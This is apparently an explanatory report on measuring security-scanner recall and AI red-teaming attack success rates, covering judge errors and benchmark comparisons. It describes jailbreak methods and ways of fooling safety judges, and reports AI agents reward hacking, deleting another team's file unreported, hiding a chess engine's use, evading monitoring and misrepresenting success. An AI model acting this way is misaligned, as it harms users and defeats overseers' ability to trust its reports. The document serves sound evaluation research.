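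The other two analysers missed 76 and 93 of the 95, so a clean report on the same contract could be excellent evidence or worthless, depending on which tool produced it. Abdelaziz and colleagues also cite a study by Chaliasos and colleagues in which the tested tools could not detect 75% of 127 major attacks on blockchain finance. Even Slither's result is good evidence only about reentrancy, and someone deciding whether to put money into a contract also needs to know about every other way that money could be stolen.

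Buyers rarely see figures like these. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers described in papers up to the end of 2024. Only 39 of the papers (16%) reported recall, while 182 reported how many flaws the tool found. To measure recall, researchers need programs whose flaws are already labelled, but many chose their own test programs instead. In 147 of the papers, the researchers discussed no limitations.

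Those are mostly research tools, and commercial vendors may know more about their own products. But customers can't easily check what vendors tell them, especially when the licence forbids publishing comparisons.

These studies are all about code, and they don't measure the recall of AI red-teaming scanners, which could be better or worse.

### Why scanners miss flaws

Scanners have no check for many kinds of flaw. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has more than 900 entries, and the analysers reviewed by Hermann and colleagues covered an average of 2.75 each. Researchers have concentrated on a few well-known problems, such as memory errors and malicious database commands. They have paid much less attention to insecure design and bad configuration, although both are on a widely used list of the ten most serious risks for web applications.

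Design errors are especially difficult for an analyser to detect because the code may do exactly what its author intended. Suppose a billing website lets any customer open any invoice by changing the number in the address. Every line may be correct, but nobody wrote a rule about who may see which invoices. An analyser can't detect that the rule is missing unless someone specifies that invoices are private.

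Even when a scanner checks for a type of flaw, the check may be too narrow. Charoenwet and colleagues found a program that downloaded and ran outside code over an insecure connection. CodeQL had rules for this kind of mistake, but some looked for functions from OpenSSL, a common security library, while the program used Windows functions.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, studied errors that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed. Some of the causes were tiny:

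- PMD warned about a line that set a constant to 42 but missed the same line when the number was in parentheses.
- It also had a rule against comparing a variable with a bare number. It caught a comparison with 8 and missed one with 3 + 5.
- SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs, warned about a faulty way of comparing two pieces of text, but stopped warning when the programmer marked one of them as unchangeable.

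Across all 350 errors, both false alarms and misses, the most common cause was a case that the rule's writer hadn't thought of (36%), followed by a language feature or library that the analyser didn't handle (29%). An unchanged analyser can therefore become less reliable when programmers start using a new version of Java.

Analysers miss other flaws because of deliberate shortcuts in their design. Following data through a large program can involve an enormous number of possible paths, so many analysers examine one function at a time and rely on assumptions about the others or ignore them. Of the 246 tools in the 2026 review, 53 tracked data only within single functions. Hassler and colleagues suggest that this is why static analysers did badly on flaws in which one part of a program discards a piece of memory and another later tries to use it.

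Many tools, like FindBugs, also don't report doubtful cases, to keep false alarms down. Facebook's engineers argued for concentrating on false alarms because they are much easier to count than misses. That is a reasonable way to build a tool that people will use, but it means a lack of warnings can reflect the decision to limit false alarms as much as the state of the code.

Sometimes a scan doesn't finish. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL for more than two weeks on a group of 19 programs without getting any results, and counted all the flaws in those programs as missed. A team in that position needs to see that the scan failed, because a dashboard that shows only the number of findings will show zero.

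Fuzzers also miss flaws in code they never run, and in some of the seven programs they never reached many of the flawed parts. One flaw in the test appeared only on 32-bit computers, and every fuzzer missed it because the researchers had built the programs for 64-bit ones. Fuzzers and static analysers miss flaws for different reasons, so using one of each makes more sense than using several fuzzers, which mostly found the same flaws.

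Users also do little to correct misses. Cui and colleagues collected 270 false alarms and only 80 misses from public reports. When they tested the analysers on altered programs, they found 14 new errors, 12 of which were misses. The second sample is small and their method may have favoured misses, but the contrast is what one would expect if users rarely notice them.

### What practitioners expect from a scanner

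Poor recall does no harm to someone who knows about it and plans accordingly. *False negative* (Ami, Moran and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed evidence on whether practitioners do this. The researchers interviewed 20 people for about an hour each, who worked on products ranging from car sensors to banking software. They recruited ten from an earlier survey and ten through professional contacts.

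The interviewees agreed that no tool can find everything, but most assumed that a static analyser would find every flaw of the kinds it claimed to cover. One engineer, when asked whether this assumption rested on evidence, said it was "based on belief" and pointed to the tool's good user ratings and the many developers who used it. The studies of C analysers contradict this assumption. In the 2022 tests, all six analysers had checks for memory errors or related faults, but together they missed between 32% and 66% of such flaws, depending on the criterion.

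Ami and colleagues summarise the assumption as a belief that analysers "should or do" find everything in scope. Someone who says an analyser should find everything may only be saying what they want from the tool, not what they believe it does. The interviewees gave no estimates of recall to compare with the measured ones, so we can't tell how far off the typical interviewee was.

Only one of the 20 had tested the candidate tools thoroughly before choosing one. That engineer, who worked on car sensors, started with a list of 10 to 15 analysers, cut it to four and tried those on a custom set of examples. Six others had chosen purely by popularity, good documentation or ease of use, and four had picked what they or a colleague already knew. The rest gave reasons that included price, regulation and orders from management. Those who knew of public benchmarks mostly distrusted them, either because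 they seemed too basic or because vendors had contributed examples that suited their own products.

Nearly all the interviewees said they would rather have more false alarms than more misses, so this carelessness doesn't come from indifference to missed flaws. The car-sensor engineer said of a false negative, "that one is going to kill you." Some interviewees would accept a tool even if 80% of its findings were false, whereas Microsoft's developers had been much less tolerant of false alarms.

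The results may differ because Ami and colleagues asked about security, while the Microsoft survey covered all kinds of bugs. People may also overstate their patience in an interview. One interviewee had told a former employer that a tool with 80% false findings was "a waste of time", and another had dropped analysers that produced nothing but false alarms. The second would have read through 100 false alarms if any real flaws had seemed likely to be among them.

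Most of the people who feared misses but didn't test for them said they expected manual code review to catch whatever the analyser missed. But they also said they used analysers because manual review has blind spots. Ami and colleagues call this a paradox, and it would be one if each check were supposed to guarantee the other.

A milder version of the reasoning is sound. If a scanner misses half the flaws and reviewers independently miss half, only a quarter get past both. But the two checks may not be independent. Reviewers and scanners may miss the same difficult flaws, or reviewers may check less carefully because the scanner has already passed the code. If reviewers then miss 80% of the flaws the scanner missed, 40% of all flaws get through, which is hardly better than the 50% that careful reviewers would miss without a scanner.

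One interviewee, who worked with a company's internal static analysis team, said that flaws the tool misses go unnoticed because nobody reports them or checks for them. Others had reasons not to report the misses they noticed. Some couldn't show their employer's code to a vendor, and some had reported problems before and seen nothing happen. Most interviewees said that misses had never harmed them. That may be true, but people who don't look for misses would say this even if they had been harmed.

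Twenty volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and Ami and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A few of the 20 were openly sceptical. A developer of web server software said that the most serious vulnerability reports the project received came from people, not tools.

### Do people check less when a machine has helped?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people tend to trust automated results, especially when a tool is usually right. A scanner that usually works could therefore make its users less alert to its failures.

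The closest experiments with programmers concern AI assistants that write code. In a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, those who used an assistant rigged to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure programs. Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often accepted it, including an outdated method of protecting data called MD5, and failed to check the output properly. Reminders about security reduced the problem. Both experiments are fairly direct evidence of automation bias, but the error they studied was accepting a bad suggestion. With a clean scan, the error would be overlooking a problem because the scanner raised no alarm.

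In a study of 47 students and professionals, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This false confidence was uneven, since participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant and copy its output.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other experiments, neither of which found that assistants make code less secure. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a task in C, and those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In a study by Asare and colleagues, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure solutions to a harder problem when they used GitHub Copilot, but the researchers found no effect on an easier one.

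Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own with Google's Gemini. They hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Gemini and a third the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and scored each working solution from 0 to 5, with one point for each common flaw it avoided.

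The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences weren't statistically significant, but if anything they suggested that code written with AI was more secure. About 19% of the Gemini users stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of the others. But over 90% of the solutions in every group were open to forged requests from other websites. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Eleven of the Gemini users said they relied on their own knowledge to judge its suggestions, while one trusted the code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure.

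The null result counts against the idea that AI help reliably makes code worse. It provides little evidence about overconfidence, because Jost and colleagues compared trust only between users of the free and paid versions, and found no difference. They didn't test whether Gemini users felt surer of their finished code than people who had worked alone. The experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one in either direction.

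Bappy and colleagues watched 15 professional engineers use Gemini on coding tasks that involved security. None mentioned security in their first request, even those who had just discussed the relevant vulnerabilities in an interview. They trusted the assistant about as much with security-critical code as with routine code. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the assistant caused this. But it shows that people who know about a risk may not act on that knowledge while working, which is a reason for caution about any survey that asks only what people believe.

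Some of the engineers had developed their own precautions, such as asking the assistant at the end whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues report that these habits helped when people used them. But an assistant that answers "no" is in effect giving its own work a clean report, and the share of real flaws it catches is unknown.

### Users who say they don't trust scanners

Surveys suggest that many users are skeptical of automated scanning. Abdelaziz and colleagues asked 150 smart-contract developers and auditors what kept them from trusting and adopting analysers, and 70% named high rates of false positives. In a June 2026 survey by Cobalt, only about 9% of respondents trusted fully automated AI scanning, though Cobalt benefits from a low figure because it sells penetration testing by people.

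Neither survey establishes how people treat a clean report. Someone who distrusts a tool's findings because it raises too many false alarms may be especially reassured when it reports nothing. The clean-scan formula gives little support for that reaction, since the value of a clean report depends on recall. Someone who says they distrust full automation could also still accept a particular clean result just before a launch.

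The claim that people overtrust clean code scans is mostly an inference, though a fairly strong one. Apart from individual cases such as Equifax, which suffered a huge data breach in 2017 after a scan had failed to find the flaw, none of the evidence concerns what people did after seeing a clean report. Ami and colleagues found that some practitioners depend on analysers they have never tested and assume these tools miss less than measurements show. Perry and colleagues found that machine help can leave people with worse code and more confidence in it, but they tested a coding assistant, not a scanner, and not all later experiments found worse code. Security experience seems to protect some users, and the surveys make it unlikely that everyone overtrusts scans.

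A fairly inexpensive experiment could test how a clean scan report affects reviewers. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same flawed code, show one group a clean scan report, and compare how long each group searched, how many flaws it found and how sure it was that none remained.

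## What does an AI scanner's attack success rate measure?

An AI red-teaming scanner can't report its own recall, so its users rely instead on the attack success rate (ASR) to compare products, check whether a fix worked and decide whether a system is ready to launch. In each case, they assume that the rate applies beyond the replies in one log.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when that assumption holds. It starts with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those percentages describe only the people in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the drug is treating them as estimates of how other patients would do, and three-year survival as a good measure of success. If the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new drug and three-year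 survival for the old one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they enrolled.

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, given a set of goals, conditions and success criteria. For a bank's chatbot, the goals might include learning another customer's balance or triggering a fraudulent transfer. The conditions include what the attackers know, how many tries they get, and the chatbot's instructions and filters. The success criteria determine which replies count as successful attacks, for instance whether an invented account number counts the same as a real one.

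A scan uses a list of prompts as a stand-in for the goals, and a judge that makes mistakes as a stand-in for the success criteria. A fair comparison of two scans therefore requires that their rates estimate comparable things and that each does so accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an exact definition isn't enough, since a tester could define a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it precisely without learning anything about safety.

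Srivastava and colleagues suggest running several sessions to get a ballpark figure, which is sensible because it averages out luck. But if one scan used banking prompts and the other used general ones, their attack success rates would measure different things no matter how many sessions each included.

Test conditions sometimes differ between models for a good reason. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a public index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services, but ran open models itself, without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker faces, since anyone who downloads an open model can run it without classifiers. The index is less useful to a company that plans to run an open model with its own classifiers, because Artificial Analysis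 didn't test that combination.

### How repeated tries change the rate

In research on jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse), "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that the attackers achieved, though the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. The rate can be far higher if attackers get many tries at each goal and need only one success.

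Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, so the chance that K tries all fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
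| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A team might scan its chatbot with ten tries per goal and get an ASR of 40%. If it then adds a filter and switches to a quicker scan with one try per goal, it might get 5%. The bottom row shows that the team could get these results even if the filter did nothing.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison like this in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One attack, GCG, adds a string of odd-looking text to the request and refines it over 500 steps. The other, Huang and colleagues' own method, is called generation exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

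For GCG, each request got one reply, generated using the final version of the added text. For generation exploitation, each request got 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted it. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, because someone who can easily ask 392 times cares about the best of the 392 replies. But a fair comparison should give GCG 392 tries too, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its run.

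They also repeated part of the experiment to see whether the settings themselves mattered, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

Both results are possible because the same average can come from different spreads of success across requests. Suppose model A always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while model B has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, both have an ASR of about 20%. With 50 tries, A stays at 20% and B reaches almost 100%. More random settings made Llama 2 a little more like model B. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost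 no chance of success to a small one.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one plain try. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline attack success rate was 0.31. The best jailbreak reached 0.88, but most scored below 0.6. In a second rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each without a jailbreak, using a very random sampling setting, and got 0.83.

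They used a different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But much of the clever attacks' apparent advantage could have come from trying 50 times. The researchers chose these old models to check earlier studies, so the figures don't show how easy it is to jailbreak a current model.

The same ambiguity can affect an ordinary scan. Garak calculates ASR per reply and normally collects five replies to each prompt, so a scan with 168 prompts produces 840 replies. If 40 of those replies are failures, the ASR is 4.8%. The share of prompts that worked at least once would be 24% if the failures came from 40 different prompts, but 4.8% if they came from only eight. Users can work out both rates from Garak's complete log, but readers of published research often can't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and omit the calculation from their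 released code.

Some companies use a high ASR to advertise their tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents doing office work, claims "leading ASR" on models from every provider. A higher ASR than a rival benchmark's could reflect stronger attacks, which would be valuable, but it could also reflect easier goals or more tries. To tell which, a buyer would need to see both benchmarks run with the same goals, number of tries and success criteria.

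### When the harmful prompts aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues designed their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, with ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were flawed.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. The adult content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

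They examined the political category in detail. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category achieved an ASR of over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Complying with only one of the ten requests would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would have an ASR of 0.90, although it might have followed the policy perfectly.

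A scanner's user can check for this problem by sending the prompts undisguised and reading the ones that succeed. If the model answers most of the prompts in a category, the category may contain ordinary questions, or it may contain requests that the model should refuse but doesn't. The user has to read the prompts to tell these apart, and can't just delete those with high success rates.

Artificial Analysis made failures easier to recognise by limiting its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. A good score is therefore little evidence of safety in those areas, which may matter more to an employer screening job applicants with a chatbot.

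The index also corrects for a weakness of any ASR based on refusals: a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. The combined score reflects usability as well as safety, but two models can get the same score with different mixtures of dangerous compliance and needless refusal.

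### Comparing models on Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results for 78 models on up to 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. Like an ASR, the result is the share of runs that count as failures under set conditions, so the same rules of comparison apply, although it isn't strictly an ASR because nobody is attacking the agent.

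The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

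Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The models were tested on the same scenarios with the same definition of cheating, so the large gaps between their rates are informative, provided the judging is equally accurate for each model. If every scenario has equal weight, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others.

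The smaller gaps are much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon lie just outside it, but they have margins of error too. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would be more precise than comparing their averages, because it would remove the effect of some scenarios being more tempting than others. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a rough version of this comparison is possible.

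**Other conditions** could produce very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of agents that use tools, simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8% with the same models. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios may not hold for a company that gives its agents more difficult work.

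An agent's behavior also depends on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A company that plans to run agents in teams therefore needs a rate measured under those conditions.

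Even what counts as "cheating" can depend on a few words. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a chess game and told it that the game tested "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition requiring the moves to come from the model's own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five runs.

Five runs is a small sample, but a change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is unlikely to be luck. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The model never disclosed the engine in its final answer, which makes this innocent explanation less convincing. Either way, anyone comparing cheating rates needs to know how clearly each test stated its rules.

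Gray Swan's 62.8% doesn't predict how often agents will cheat in **real use**, because a test scenario has to offer some opportunity to cheat and many everyday tasks may not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success also in around 2%, possibly with some overlap. These figures illustrate the difference between tests and real use, but they neither confirm nor contradict Gray Swan's result, because the models, tasks and definitions differed.

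Rates from **different benchmarks** on the tracker can't be compared directly either. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack succeeds on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical misuse is 1.4%, which would become about 19% within 15 attempts if attempts were independent. Its rate for cheating is 0.8%, but the two rates don't show that the model is more likely to help with chemical weapons than to cheat.

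Another benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal gives an attack success rate of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 15 attempts. This is presumably the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds, since no whole number of successes out of 15 makes 94.3%. In a public red-teaming competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, people broke the same model's safeguards in 11.4% of attempts. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so counting 15 attempts instead of one could explain most of the difference. The rest is hard to interpret because the attacks may also differ in kind.

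Model rankings also change between benchmarks. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on the cheating benchmark. The injection results are relevant to a buyer whose agents read email from strangers, but no single ranking on the tracker would identify the safest model for every job.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But this means outsiders can't check the items for faults the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the political requests, and have to trust Gray Swan's judgement about what counts as cheating. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

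### People don't all succeed at the same rate

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Gray Swan's competitions help test this assumption because real people choose the attacks. In one competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made that many attempts, with a 2.8% chance each time, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once.

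Only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Many of the others may have made just a few attempts, and some people were probably far more skilled or chose easier targets. Anyone who finds a working attack can also reuse it. The average success rate of 2.8% therefore describes neither a typical beginner nor an expert with a working method, and using it in the formula would give a misleading forecast for both.

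*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports a cost instead of a success rate: how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost accounts for repeated tries and is easier to compare with what a real attacker could afford, but it still depends on which attacks the testers thought of.

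Red teaming often doesn't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests whose results people might compare, and they recognise that much red teaming aims only to find examples of bad behaviour, including unanticipated kinds. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, the bank can start fixing the flaw without knowing whether the attack succeeds once in ten tries or once in a thousand. The rate would still help the bank decide how urgent the fix is.

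## How reliable is the automated judge behind the score?

Two scans with the same goals and the same number of tries can still report different attack success rates if their judges make different errors. A judge can miss a successful attack or count a harmless reply as a success, and a reader can't detect either error from the score alone.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Word-matching rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they ignore context. They make up 82% of the judges built into the scanner garak, according to *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). Brokman and colleagues found that a rule in another scanner, Giskard, classified any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it marked a reply as safe even though the model said it was "able and willing to make unethical content". One of garak's rules missed a reply in which a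 model had taken on a forbidden character, because the rule matches "ANTI-DAN:" and the model had left out the colon.

Rules also raise false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

**Trained classifiers** learn from replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless. They don't depend on a single keyword, but a change of style can cause errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 100 replies, half of them harmful, and then on the same replies rewritten as stories by a language model. Fresh human labels for the stories matched the original ones. The classifier from HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% as stories. That is only 12 extra misses, so the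 size of the effect is uncertain. Two of the other three classifiers also missed more of the harmful replies as stories. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all four slightly more accurate.

This matters for scanners because many attacks ask for a story, as garak's dead-relative probe does. The same framing that gets past the model's defences could also make the judge miss that the attack worked.

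Deliberate attempts to fool the judges caused more errors. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, missed every harmful reply when the researchers added harmless text before and after it.

Language models can also act as judges when given the prompt, the reply and scoring instructions. They handle context better but sometimes misapply their instructions. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the attacker asked for two answers, a standard one and a "jailbreak" one. The target refused in the first and explained how to hide one's digital tracks in the second. The judge identified the explanation but counted any refusal as a failed attack.

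In another example, a model refused to teach a user how to hack a school's computers. Giskard had used a language model to write requirements for a safe reply, and one of them was that the reply give users a way to report problems. The refusal didn't do this, so the judge marked it as a failure.

### What judge errors do to a score

Let a be the share of attacks that really succeed. TPR, the true positive rate, is the judge's recall, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Real successes then add TPR × a to the score, and failed attacks add FPR × (1 − a):

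expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On system A, it catches 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the expected score is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On system B, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the expected score is 60%, and the difference of 14 percentage points comes entirely from the judge.

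Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

The next table keeps the judge's error rates fixed and varies the true success rate.

| True success rate | Expected score, system A | Expected score, system B |
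|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 30% |
| 2% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 84% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on system A succeed. The judge catches about 15 of them and wrongly flags about 157 of the other 980, so the scan reports a success rate of 17% when the true rate is 2%. The team gets a false alarm about the overall rate and may also wrongly believe that the five successful attacks the judge missed had failed. If the developers fix all 20 weaknesses, the score falls only from 17% to 16%, and they may conclude that the work achieved nothing.

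Judge errors tend to make the score too high for safe systems and too low for very vulnerable ones. With system A's error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 40%, and above that the score understates the problem.

*Agentic Security* gives error rates roughly as high as System B's for the word-matching rules that come with most red-teaming tools. If 2% of attacks succeed, only about 6% of the replies that such a rule flags are real successes. People who have to read the flagged replies may well develop alert fatigue.

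*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge declares success. A false alarm can therefore also stop an attack before the attacker sends the next message, which might have worked.

### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A's 17.2%, this gives (0.172 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, together with a confidence interval. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled.

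Small mistakes in those error rates change the corrected result a lot. If the FPR is 14% rather than 16%, the same score implies a true rate of about 5%. If it is 18%, the formula gives −1%, which is impossible. With 100 failed attacks in the calibration set, an FPR of 16% can be measured only to within about seven points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take about 5,000 failed attacks.

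The correction has produced impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it in a different field, to check how often AI recommenders suggest items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, part of the calibration relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes less stable as TPR gets closer to FPR. If they are equal, the score is the same whatever the true rate, so the true rate can't be recovered from it. The paper also notes that using one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. If a team corrected system B's 60% using the judge's error rates on system A, it would get 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw score was.

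### How often judges are wrong

In a 2024 comparison, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable. The researchers excluded ambiguous replies, so these errors were on fairly clear cases. The scanners have changed a lot since then.

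*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst figures. It compared the verdicts of four judges from 2024 with 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy was tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to that. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

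This result is less general than it sounds because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do better on all the replies from an ordinary scan. Nobody read the replies that StrongREJECT had not flagged, so the study provides little evidence of how many harmful replies judges miss.

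The paper's counts and percentages also conflict. It lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of its five-point harm scale. If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the replies it flagged.

False positives build up when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a model never complies with harmful requests, but a judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If the errors are independent, 87% of the requests will have at least one flagged reply after 100 tries each. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for the judge's precision. They recommend counting an attack on a request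 as successful only after collecting several flagged replies.

Adding more judges wasn't a reliable remedy. On several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Newer judges

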